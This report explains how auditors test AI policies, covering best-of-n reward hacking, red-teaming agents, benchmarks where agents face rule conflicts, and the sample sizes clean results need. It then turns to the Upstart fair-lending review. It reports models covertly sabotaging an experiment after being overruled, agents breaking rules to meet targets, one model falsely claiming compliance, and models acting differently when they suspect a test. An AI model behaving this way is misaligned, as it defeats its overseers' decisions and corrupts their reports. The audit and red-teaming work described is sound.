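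Suppose the insurer uses a language model to write *n* drafts of each renewal email, and sends the draft that a second model scores as most likely to keep the customer. If 2% of drafts are misleading and being misleading doesn't affect a draft's score, the email sent is misleading 2% of the time, whatever *n* is. If misleading drafts always score higher than honest ones, the email sent is misleading 64% of the time when *n* is 50.

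A common training objective rewards high scores and penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that a variant of best-of-*n*, in which *n* is random, comes very close to this solution. An auditor can therefore imitate a weaker penalty by drawing more answers.

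*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows that choosing the highest-scoring of many answers can reduce accuracy. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a small language model and used a reward model to choose one. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. When they subtracted a penalty from the scores of answers unlike the model's typical ones, accuracy with 512 answers was 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. These findings are compatible with Gui and colleagues' more reassuring results, which concern the top eighth of answers, a much weaker selection than the best of 512.

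The auditor should therefore try several values of *n*. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the true quality of the selected answer changes direction at most once as *n* grows. This holds if quality changes direction at most once along the score ranking, but not in general. Suppose every answer in the lower half of the ranking is a violation, and so is every answer between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The selected answer is then a violation 59% of the time when *n* is 1, 37% when it is 3, 71% when it is 25 and 13% when it is 200. The example is contrived, but it shows that a violation share that falls at small *n* can still rise later.

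Best-of-*n* draws all its answers from one model, so even 10,000 answers count as a single sample of the policies that the training recipe might produce. Each repeated training run adds another. Best-of-*n* also leaves the model unchanged, so selecting a cheating answer to one question does not affect how the model answers the next. In training, rewarding a cheat on one problem can make the model cheat on others.

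If a model cheats once in 10,000 answers, best-of-*n* with 512 draws has only a 5% chance of including a cheat. The average training run in Deng and colleagues' dataset sampled about 59,000 answers, which would include about six cheats at that rate, and training could reinforce each of them. Finding no violations with best-of-*n* is therefore weak evidence that training won't produce them.

### The cost of running it again

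The 325 coding runs averaged about 28 GPU-hours each, with about 13 for the smaller model and about 49 for the larger one. The table shows the approximate cost of 59 and 299 runs. If none of the runs shows a violation, 59 runs are enough to support a violation share below 5%, and 299 are enough to support one below 1%.

| Model | One run | 59 runs | 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13 GPU-hours | 790 | 4,000 |
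| Average of all 325 runs | 28 GPU-hours | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 4 billion parameters | 49 GPU-hours | 2,900 | 14,700 |

A company could manage these costs, but the models are tiny by current standards and the runs covered only the last stage of training. If one full training run of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, occupied the developer's largest cluster for three months, 59 runs in a row would take almost 15 years, whoever performed them. An auditor of such a model needs a method that takes less computing time.

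A smaller model trained with the same recipe can sometimes stand in for the large one. The coding simulator learned from a model with about a seventh as many parameters as the one it predicted. But in the shipping experiments, an auditor who tested only the small model would have concluded that the documents about the charter didn't matter. Those documents had no clear effect on models with 4 billion parameters at any amount tested. With 12 billion parameters and the same amount of text, models trained on the documents followed the charter 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the control.

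The auditor can also restart from a checkpoint saved late in training and repeat only what follows. This takes much less compute, but all the new runs share the same early training. If the original model had already learned to cheat before the checkpoint, most of the reruns will probably cheat too, even if runs from scratch would usually produce models that don't. To learn what the whole training recipe usually produces, the auditor needs checkpoints from several independent runs.

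Simulation gets the most out of a small compute budget. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while five real runs of the larger model for each of the eight recipes would take about 2,000. The simulator also needed about a million answers, sampled from the larger model before training, to estimate how often that model cheated on each problem. After that, simulating each new recipe with the same problems and starting model took almost no compute.

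## Red-teaming the deployed policy and how many tests it needs

An auditor can rerun a company's training, keeping the score fixed, to see which other policies the company might have ended up with. *Red-teaming* instead searches for situations in which the deployed policy behaves badly.

Red-teaming and sampling can each find failures that the other misses. Suppose the insurer deploys the even-margin strategy, and a fault in it doubles the quote whenever a customer leaves the previous address blank. A red team that tries incomplete forms will find the fault, but an auditor who puts 59 alternative strategies through the standard tests won't, because none of those tests uses an incomplete form. Conversely, a sample of alternatives can reveal that the profit forecast favors price walking, which tests of the even-margin strategy won't.

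In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave language models simulated jobs and revised the scenarios until something went wrong. The failures they describe came to light only because of these revisions. In one scenario, an AI agent at a research lab objects to an experiment and its manager overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered covertly.

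Twenty runs show that the behaviour recurs, but Lynch and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. Eleven cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 could still have a rate of 14%. They also developed the scenario mainly against two of the models, so a low rate for another model may mean only that nobody found a version of the scenario that triggers the behaviour in that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test, so it might act differently in a real job.

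### Agents with targets to meet

A benchmark makes red-teaming repeatable by putting every model in the same situations. One benchmark from December 2025 has 40 simulated workplace scenarios in which an AI agent's performance target conflicts with its rules. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to meet the target and another that only makes clear how much depends on meeting it. In the latest results, the share of runs in which a model broke the rules ranged from 0% to 63% across 12 models, and nine of them broke the rules in at least a quarter of runs.

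Small differences between situations greatly changed how often agents broke the rules. In two of the scenarios, the agent had to check whether experimental data passed a statistical threshold and report the result. Agents broke the rules in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission, compared with 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

Newer models weren't reliably better. The violation rate rose between versions in four model families and fell in five, but only two of the changes, both increases, were clearly larger than sampling noise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios. Forty independent results without a violation support a violation rate below about 7% in scenarios of this kind.

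That benchmark puts the rules in the agent's instructions, whereas many of a real company's rules are in procedure documents. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested how much this difference matters. They wrote 97 scenarios, set in seven fictional organisations, in which the agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule. For example, the task is to release a payment that needs two signatures but has only one. The agent should leave the task unfinished and report back. Software then checks the records for a violation.

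The researchers ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of instructions to keep going and up to six automatic reminders. The table shows the average violation rates for 12 open models.

| Where the rule appears | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents that broke a rule had rarely overlooked it. When agents under pressure to finish broke a rule from a document, the rule had already appeared in front of them 98% of the time. The researchers examined 98 of these cases more closely, and in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

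An auditor's results could therefore depend on where the tests put the rule. Without pressure to finish, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b violated 13% of the rules when the user stated them and 65% when the same rules were in a document. An auditor who tested only rules stated by the user would badly underestimate the problem in a company that puts its rules in documents. The agent's own account also can't replace checking the records. Google's Gemma 4 26B reported that it had complied after 12 of the 20 violations that the researchers examined.

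Neither benchmark estimates how often deployed agents break rules, because people wrote the scenarios to create a conflict. Lee and colleagues also tested no proprietary models. Rule-breaking under pressure was common among the models they did test, so a company using one of those models has good reason to test its own setup.

### How much a clean result proves

The earlier arithmetic for sampling policies also applies to sampling situations. If an auditor draws test cases independently from the situations that arise in use, 299 tests without a violation support the claim that the violation rate is below 1%.

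Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change an auditor's mind. Let *p*₁ be an unacceptable violation rate and *p*₀ an acceptable one. After *n* clean tests, the odds that the rate is *p*₁ rather than *p*₀ change by a factor of

[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose the auditor initially considers violation rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 clean tests, the size of one widely used benchmark, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. A benchmark that is informative about common violations can therefore be nearly useless for rare ones.

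Rare violations still matter in a heavily used system. Developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They try to forecast the failures that such small tests miss. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that looks safe may produce a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts. Their method estimates the probability of a bad answer for every test query and extrapolates from the ten highest.

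The extrapolation assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the probability of a bad answer to the worst query. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 queries does so once in 1,000 attempts. The factor is then 0.75, and the forecast is about once in 180 attempts for the worst of 10,000 queries and about once in 49 for the worst of 100,000.

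Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a problem needs attention before release. But the method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment, so it can't forecast failures in kinds of situations that the tests left out.

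An auditor may also want realistic examples of a rare behaviour, to see what it looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing them efficiently. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples answers until enough of them show the behaviour and then trains the model on those. This baseline still needs slow sampling to find the first examples.

All these calculations are too optimistic if the tests resemble one another. Developers can train one language model to red-team another, but rewarding it only for success may make it repeat itself. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared the tests that a red-teaming model wrote for the same type of bad behaviour before and after such training. In three experiments, the tests written after training were only 61% to 63% as varied, even though more of them succeeded. A thousand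 tests from such a model could therefore provide as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent tests, as with perturbed versions of the same network.

Tests can be worded differently and still test the same thing. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, sort tests into a grid by type of harm and style of request, and train several red-teaming models to fill different parts of it. This improved coverage by about 28% over earlier methods. An auditor of the insurer could make a similar grid of rules and customer types to find combinations nobody has tested.

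### A policy that differs on only one branch

Broad coverage is especially hard to achieve when a policy behaves unusually in only one place. In Shihab and colleagues' hidden-branch example, the extreme case mentioned earlier, each of *M* equally good policies behaves unusually on only one of *M* branches. The policy goes down a branch chosen at random, with all branches equally likely.

The auditor knows all this, and that the company picked one of the *M* policies at random to deploy. The auditor wants to work out which one, and can ask what the deployed policy would do in any situation.

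Suppose the auditor asks about *n* different branches. The unusual one is among them with probability *n*/*M*, and the auditor then has the answer. Otherwise, *M* − *n* policies remain, and nothing the auditor has seen separates them. A guess is right with probability 1/(*M* − *n*). The total chance of success is

*n*/*M* + [(*M* − *n*)/*M*] × [1/(*M* − *n*)] = (*n* + 1)/*M*.

More generally, if at most *b* policies behave unusually in any one situation, the chance of success is at most (*nb* + 1)/*M*. When *b* is 1, a 90% chance of success takes at least 57 queries for 64 policies and 921 for 1,024.

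Those numbers are high compared with the best case, in which every answer halves the list and ten answers pick out one policy from 1,024. Shihab and colleagues measure the size of a near-optimal set by this number of halvings. They count two policies as different only if their occupancy measures (how often they take each action in each state) are far enough apart. In the hidden-branch example, each extra halving doubles the number of queries, so they call the problem exponentially hard.

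### Thousands of routes and 14 queries

A much larger set of policies can be far easier to audit. On a grid of eight by eight squares, a shortest route between opposite corners consists of seven moves right and seven moves down, in any order, which gives 3,432 equally good routes. The auditor can find the deployed policy's route by asking for its first move, following it to the next square, and asking again. The first answer eliminates half the candidates, and fourteen queries reveal the whole route.

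| Example | Equally good policies | Queries to identify the deployed one |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden branch | 64 | 57 for a 90% chance |
| Hidden branch | 256 | 230 for a 90% chance |
| Hidden branch | 1,024 | 921 for a 90% chance |
| 4 × 4 grid | 20 | 6 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 252 | 10 |
| 8 × 8 grid | 3,432 | 14 |

The difficulty depends on how many candidate strategies each answer can eliminate. If the insurer's near-optimal strategies differ in their general level of prices, almost any quote will eliminate many of them. But if each strategy overcharges a different small group of customers, most quotes will eliminate at most one.

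### When the answers are noisy

In both examples, each query reveals the exact probability that the policy takes each action. An auditor of a real system often sees only one action per query and has to repeat the query to estimate the probabilities.

Suppose a sales chatbot covers 64 topics and offers a discount in 50% of its conversations, except on one unknown topic, where it offers one in 54%. Shihab and colleagues prove that detecting whether such a topic exists takes on the order of *M*/β samples, where *M* is the number of topics and β measures how much one answer reveals about whether a topic is unusual. When the difference in rates is small, β is proportional to its square, so halving the difference quadruples the number of samples needed. For this example, they give a scale of 40,000 samples. A practical method that checks every topic and guards against false alarms would need about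 830,000. If the unusual rate were 58%, the scale would be 10,000 samples and the practical method would need about 210,000.

These scales are rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors. In another example, Shihab and colleagues trained policies to play a version of the video game Breakout and altered the action on one of 10,000 screens. The change was large and easy to recognize, and their formula gives a scale of 2,773 samples. But an auditor with 2,773 samples would miss most of the screens, so the real requirement must be higher. They give a figure of about 128,000 samples for the practical method.

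### Identifying a policy and ruling out a violation

A compliance review doesn't usually need to identify the deployed policy. In the hidden-branch example, if the unusual action breaks a rule, all *M* candidates are violators, so the auditor knows that the deployed policy is one before making any queries. If the unusual action is harmless, none of the candidates is a violator, and the auditor doesn't need to know which one the company deployed. If the rule applies only to branch 5, a single query about that branch shows whether the deployed policy complies.

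The problem becomes hard again if the company might also have deployed a policy with no unusual action. The auditor then has to find out whether there is a violation at all. If there is one, the auditor needs 58 queries for a 90% chance of finding it among 64 branches and 922 among 1,024, almost the same as before. The noisy version of the theorem is about this kind of question, so it is more directly relevant to compliance.

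Shihab and colleagues say they built the example to isolate the difficulty, and they don't claim that most environments resemble it. Its branches have nothing in common, so testing one gives no information about the policy's behavior on the others. Real violations often follow a pattern. For example, an insurer that raises prices for loyal customers probably does so in most regions, so a modest number of paired quotes would reveal it.

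A violation on one of *M* equally likely branches is also rare in use. With 1,024 branches, it affects about one case in 1,000, which is still about 1,000 people if the insurer has a million customers. Whether a regulator should spend much to find them depends on how badly the insurer treats them. An auditor needs to test about 3,070 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the violation at least once, or 973 if they can list the branches and test them without repeating any.

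### Staying close to a trusted policy

A company can make its system easier to audit by training it to stay close to a policy that people have already checked. Shihab and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score:

penalized score = *S*(π) − λ*D*(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the trusted reference policy and λ sets the size of the penalty. *D* is the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

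If the reference has the best possible ordinary score, no other policy can score higher to offset the penalty. Any policy whose penalized score is within α of the reference's is therefore at most α/λ from the reference. This is why a large enough penalty reduced the 252 routes in the six-by-six grid to one.

The limit on distance also limits how often the new policy can break a rule. If the reference never breaks the rule and *D* is at most 1%, the new policy breaks it in at most 1% of its decisions, weighted as in the occupancy measure. But a violation that affects one decision in 1,000 is within that limit, so a red team would still have to look for it.

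The guarantee is weaker if breaking the rule raises profit. Suppose the insurer uses the even-margin strategy as its reference, with a tolerance α of £20,000 and a λ of £1 million. If no strategy earned more than the reference, the distance could be at most 2%. But the loyalty strategy's forecast profit is £20,000 higher, and that extra profit could offset part of the penalty. In general, if the best policy earns *g* more than the reference, the limit is (α + *g*)/λ, which here is 4%.

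The reference policy must itself be trustworthy, because a penalty for departing from last year's strategy would preserve any price walking in that strategy. For a large system, Shihab and colleagues acknowledge, the penalty also requires a reliable way to estimate the distance from the reference policy.

### Letting the alternatives aim the tests

A red team can use known alternative policies to decide what to test. Shihab and colleagues consider an auditor with a list of policies that represents the whole near-optimal set. The auditor chooses questions so that any two policies on the list give different answers to at least one question, and asks the deployed policy only those questions. Two questions are enough for the insurer's three strategies. Comparing a renewal quote with a quote for an equivalent new customer reveals the loyalty strategy, and checking the price of extras distinguishes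 the other two.

This identifies the deployed policy only if the list includes something close to it. A fourth strategy might give the same two answers as the even-margin strategy but overcharge customers in one postcode. Shihab and colleagues regard producing a complete list as the hard part. Even with a complete list, the auditor in the hidden-branch example still has to check nearly every branch.

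An incomplete list can still make red-teaming much more efficient. Kaur shows that the value of a clean result depends on how much more often the tests would find a violation in a bad system than in an acceptable one. In an invented example, a testing campaign would report a violation in 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is bad fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean results from undirected tests to shift the odds between violation rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor. If a campaign would report a violation in 90% of both bad and acceptable systems, finding nothing provides no evidence about which kind of system it tested.

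A sample of alternative policies can help an auditor design a useful red-teaming campaign. If several high-scoring alternatives raise renewal prices for customers over 70, the red team can run paired quotes for those customers on the deployed policy. The auditor can also try the tests on the alternatives first. If the tests catch 18 of 20 known violators and wrongly flag 2 of 20 compliant policies, the auditor has rough estimates of the tests' detection and false-alarm rates. Those estimates apply only to violations like the ones in the sample, so the red team should save part of its budget for situations not drawn from the sample.

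## Searching for a less discriminatory model: the Upstart review and US law

Auditors usually study alternative policies to find out what could go wrong, but they can also look for one that treats people better than the deployed policy does. In US lending, that search has had a legal purpose. Between 2020 and 2024, Upstart, a company whose software decides on consumer loans, let outsiders conduct such a search on its credit model.

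### Disparate impact in three steps

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or because of a close stand-in for one. *Disparate impact* means that a rule applied equally to everyone disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anybody intended it. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, sets out the test for disparate impact in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports with that title:

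1. Does the model disproportionately disadvantage a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If it does, would another model serve the same need with less disadvantage to the group?

Under this test, a model with a disparity is unlawful if it serves no legitimate need. It is also unlawful if another model could serve its legitimate need with less disparity. Lawyers call that other model a *less discriminatory alternative*.

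The third step makes models that a company never used legally relevant. Suppose a lender's model predicts defaults well but approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The lender may keep it if no comparable model has a smaller gap, but keeping it can be unlawful if such a model exists. By contrast, an auditor can establish a breach of the ban on price walking by testing only the deployed strategy. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff has to show that the alternative model exists, which is difficult without the lender's data.

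### How Upstart came to have a monitor

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, published a test of Upstart's website. The SBPC requested quotes for a 24-year-old New Yorker refinancing $30,000 of student loans and changed only the university. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

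Upstart replied that its model and the applicant's credit report had both changed during the roughly ten weeks of testing, and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. It added that the Howard quote was better than about half of the 26 quotes in the test. The SBPC stood by its findings.

At the time, Upstart sorted about 2,700 schools into eight groups, mainly by their students' entrance-test scores. Over 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. After discussions with the SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a racial justice organisation, Upstart began grouping schools by their graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that schools serving mainly one minority group counted, on average, the same as other schools. All later tests used the model with these changes, so we can't tell from them whether the changes helped.

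Upstart denied wrongdoing but agreed to a review. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), which took effect on 1 December, made Relman Colfax the independent monitor. The firm brought in a machine-learning company, Sentrana, and a statistician, Bernard Siskin. Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million for the work, and the fee could not depend on the findings. If the first year cost more than $600,000, the parties would negotiate ways to reduce later costs.

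Upstart had to provide a representative sample of its data, and further data and documents on request. It did not have to disclose sensitive technical information, such as source code and details of its algorithms, beyond what the monitor judged reasonably necessary. The monitor chose the tests after consulting the parties, and had the final say over its reports' conclusions. The public versions of the reports had to leave out Upstart's specific test results and commercially sensitive information, so they don't give the approval rates for each group.

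Upstart also promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, or technical changes that achieved an equivalent improvement. In return, LDF and the SBPC promised not to sue it under the fair lending laws while the agreement lasted. But the parties agreed not to go to court to enforce the deal, except to protect confidential reports. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the two groups could end the agreement and regain their right to sue.

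### Measuring the gap in approvals

According to Relman Colfax's second report (November 2021), Upstart's process has three stages. A machine-learning model first predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early. A pricing engine turns those predictions into an interest rate. The applicant then gets an offer if the rate is within the limit of at least one bank that lends through Upstart. The monitor excluded applicants who failed every bank's own basic requirements, because Upstart's model had not rejected them.

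Lenders usually don't record race for loans other than mortgages, so the monitor estimated each person's race from their surname and address. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted half toward each group.

The main measure was the *adverse impact ratio*, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.88. The monitor looked for alternative models when a ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.90 threshold is stricter than the 0.80 often used in employment. For interest rates, the monitor looked for alternatives if the average difference between groups exceeded 0.30 standard deviations.

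In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. It was still below 0.90 a year later. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced some disparities in interest rates, all below the threshold. Upstart (2024), in a joint statement with LDF and the SBPC, says the monitor found no pricing disparities, but this is true only of disparities above that threshold.

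The monitor did not adjust these comparisons for credit history or other signs of creditworthiness. Such an adjustment can make a gap disappear, but making it means assuming that the lender already uses the right factors. A different set of factors might predict repayment equally well and produce a smaller gap. The monitor stressed that a gap is not a violation by itself, and that credit models often produce a gap for at least one protected group. It also assumed that Upstart's model met the second step of the legal test, but did not test this.

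### Dropping variables and retraining

To search for alternatives, the monitor built a copy of Upstart's prediction model and removed different combinations of variables. Upstart has said that its model uses over 1,500 variables, too many to test every combination, so the monitor used optimization software to look for combinations whose removal narrowed the gap while keeping most of the accuracy. For each combination, it adjusted the model's settings, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy and disparities.

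The plan was then to retrain promising alternatives inside Upstart's own systems to confirm that the results did not depend on the copy. Upstart's pricing and approval software would convert the new predictions into interest rates and approval decisions.

An alternative also could not create a new significant disparity for another group or worsen an existing one, but small side effects were acceptable. In one of the monitor's hypothetical cases, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor might accept it because 0.98 is well above 0.90.

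The most important condition was accuracy, which Upstart measures with a confidential error score that covers both default and early repayment. To estimate the score, Upstart divides past loans into several parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The monitor calculated that the average score across five parts had a standard error of 10 points. It decided to accept alternatives whose average was up to 10 points worse than the deployed model's, and this tolerance defined the near-optimal set.

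Most of the alternatives were more than 20 points worse or did not improve the approval ratios enough to be worth considering. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two that did better, Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with the deployed model, using applicants from the first quarter of 2021.

| Change from the deployed model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
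| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher (figure withheld) | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Number of loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Expected annual rate of return on the loans | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Model 2 narrowed the gap more than any other alternative within the 10-point tolerance. Model 4 narrowed it further, but the monitor would not have recommended it because its error was too high.

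Upstart collects a fee when an applicant accepts a loan, so either alternative would have directly increased its revenue. The lenders and investors would have borne the forecast losses and might then have taken their money elsewhere.

Those forecasts assume that the deployed model is right, even when it predicts a high risk of default for someone Model 2 would approve. But in a check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred. The real losses might therefore be smaller, but nobody could check this directly because there are no repayment records for people Upstart turned down.

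A fairer model could also harm borrowers by giving them loans they can't repay. The monitor therefore tested how well each model identified borrowers who later defaulted. Model 2 did as well as the deployed model at every level of risk. Its additional error may have come mainly from errors in predicting early repayment, which affects investors' profits but doesn't indicate that a borrower is in trouble. Model 4 missed more defaulters, although its predictions of default were more often correct.

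Because this was a deliberate search for models with a smaller gap, its results can't show what share of Upstart's near-optimal models have one, or how likely Upstart's usual training is to produce one. But they show that an outside reviewer can find and test plausible alternatives to a commercial model without having built the original.

### The update that overtook the search

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished. Model 2 was an alternative to the old model, so the monitor did not recommend adopting it. Instead, it recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on its current model and on future updates.

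The monitor therefore concluded only that Model 2 "would likely have been" a viable alternative. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) acknowledges that the monitor also had not checked Model 2 against one of its own conditions, that an alternative should not predict risk much less accurately for some protected groups.

The review was slow partly because safeguards for confidential information made the testing much more laborious than it would have been inside the company. The original schedule called for seven periodic reports by October 2023, but the monitor published three, the last in March 2024. If an external search takes more than a year and the model changes more often than that, the results may always be out of date. This is a good reason to have the company search at each update and let an outsider check the work.

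### How much accuracy may a fairer model lose?

By the end of the review, Upstart had adopted nearly all the recommendations. It tested for disparate impact before each update, searched for alternative models when a ratio fell below 0.90, and applied most of the monitor's conditions for accepting one. Upstart and the monitor still disagreed about how much worse an alternative could perform and remain acceptable.

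Upstart compares two models by testing both on the same parts of the data. It calculates at least 15 differences in error and checks whether they are distinguishable from zero. The monitor instead estimated how much the deployed model's error could vary and checked whether the alternative's error fell within that range.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose the deployed model's errors on three groups of borrowers are 190, 200 and 210, and an alternative's are 195, 205 and 215. The alternative's average is 5 points worse, so it passes if the tolerance is 10. But Upstart's method would reject it because it is worse by the same 5 points in every group.

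Upstart has the better argument about how to measure the difference, because its paired comparison removes much of the noise. The monitor's tolerance also depends on how much testing Upstart does. With 15 parts instead of five, the monitor calculated a tolerance of about 5 points, though it thought this was probably too narrow because the results were not independent. Model 2 would have passed either way. A 5-point error costs investors the same however many tests Upstart runs, so a tolerance based on test noise is a poor measure of what the business can afford.

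The monitor's stronger argument is that a real difference can still be too small to matter. It reasoned that because Upstart deploys a model knowing that its error could fall anywhere in a range, Upstart must consider the whole range acceptable. This is only partly convincing, since a company can accept the risk of an unlucky result without accepting a model that is worse on average.

An experiment on later loans further supports the monitor's position. The monitor trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On other loans from roughly the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse, a difference that might have been decisive under Upstart's method. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, its error was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of the five parts of that data.

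The monitor acknowledged weaknesses in the experiment. It used a simpler model than Upstart's and only one quarter of later loans. The monitor had also used data up to early 2021 to choose which variables to remove, so the alternative indirectly benefited from information about the test period. The monitor could not tell whether this affected the result.

The law also did not settle how well a less discriminatory alternative had to perform. The test in the official commentary on the credit regulations was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the US housing department declined to use that phrase in its 2013 rule. The monitor thought a court might well accept its approach, but acknowledged that another could require the alternative's measured accuracy to equal the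 deployed model's.

Lenders' practices vary too. According to the monitor, some reject an alternative only if a standard measure of accuracy falls by more than a fixed amount, such as 5%. Upstart replied that those practices might suit a bank, but that its own business depends on offering lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible. It argued that the monitor's approach would reduce that accuracy unacceptably.

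The choice of standard largely determines whether a search can lead the company to adopt a fairer model. Developers tune the deployed model to do well on a particular metric, so a fairer alternative will usually do at least slightly worse on it. The monitor warned that if the company accepts no loss, it will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

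Upstart said that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially. It had developed its own search method, *adversarial debiasing*, which uses a second model to detect disparities in the first and provide feedback to reduce them during training. Upstart planned to use this method when an approval ratio was below 0.80, or when a model with a significant disparity overpredicted defaults for a protected group. It would use a more traditional search in other cases with a ratio between 0.80 and 0.90, citing operating costs.

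The impasse and the end of the review kept the monitor from validating Upstart's new method, so the public reports can't show whether that method would have produced a fairer model than the monitor's search did. The monitor recommended that, if the method worked, Upstart should use it whenever a ratio was below 0.90.

The joint statement describes the dispute as a disagreement over a particular model that the monitor proposed, while the final report describes it as one over the standard for judging any alternative. The final report's description fits the history better, since Model 2 was already obsolete when the monitor made its recommendation.

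### The 2026 rule on credit discrimination

The review relied mainly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law that covers all kinds of credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the Act's main regulation, has since changed its position. On 22 April 2026, it issued a final rule that removes the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, and states that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026).

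On this reading, a lender can't break the Act merely by ignoring a less discriminatory alternative. That is a large change from April 2023, when the head of the Bureau's fair lending office called rigorous searches for alternatives "a critical component of fair lending compliance management". According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the Bureau argues that the Act's wording, unlike that of some other antidiscrimination laws, does not provide for disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that no earlier rule in the Act's nearly 50-year history had taken this position, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it.

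Courts may not agree with the Bureau. Some have allowed disparate-impact claims under the Act, and a federal court in Massachusetts cited several of those decisions in a 2009 case against the tax preparer H&R Block. It was still unclear whether judges would adopt the Bureau's interpretation when the law firm Greenberg Traurig analysed the change in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Act still bans disparate treatment, so a lender can't, for example, use race as a variable in a credit model.

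The 2026 rule also affects another way of reducing disparities. During the impasse, Upstart had proposed a *special purpose credit program*, a type of lending that the Act permits for disadvantaged groups. It would have offered some applicants lower rates based on their census tracts. LDF, the SBPC and the monitor decided they were not in a position to endorse it. The rule prohibits such programs from selecting people by race, color, national origin or sex, and adds other restrictions. NCLC, a consumer law centre, says for-profit lenders can now hardly offer such programs.

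The rule does not amend the disparate-impact provisions of other federal laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans, home improvement loans and refinancing, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. A less discriminatory alternative can therefore still matter legally for a mortgage model, even if the Bureau is right about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Fair Housing Act does not cover ordinary personal loans unrelated to housing.

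In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, so a rule about credit can't remove it. As the monitor described them in 2022, federal employment guidelines said that if two selection procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. That wording allows some difference in performance, but it doesn't set a numerical tolerance either.

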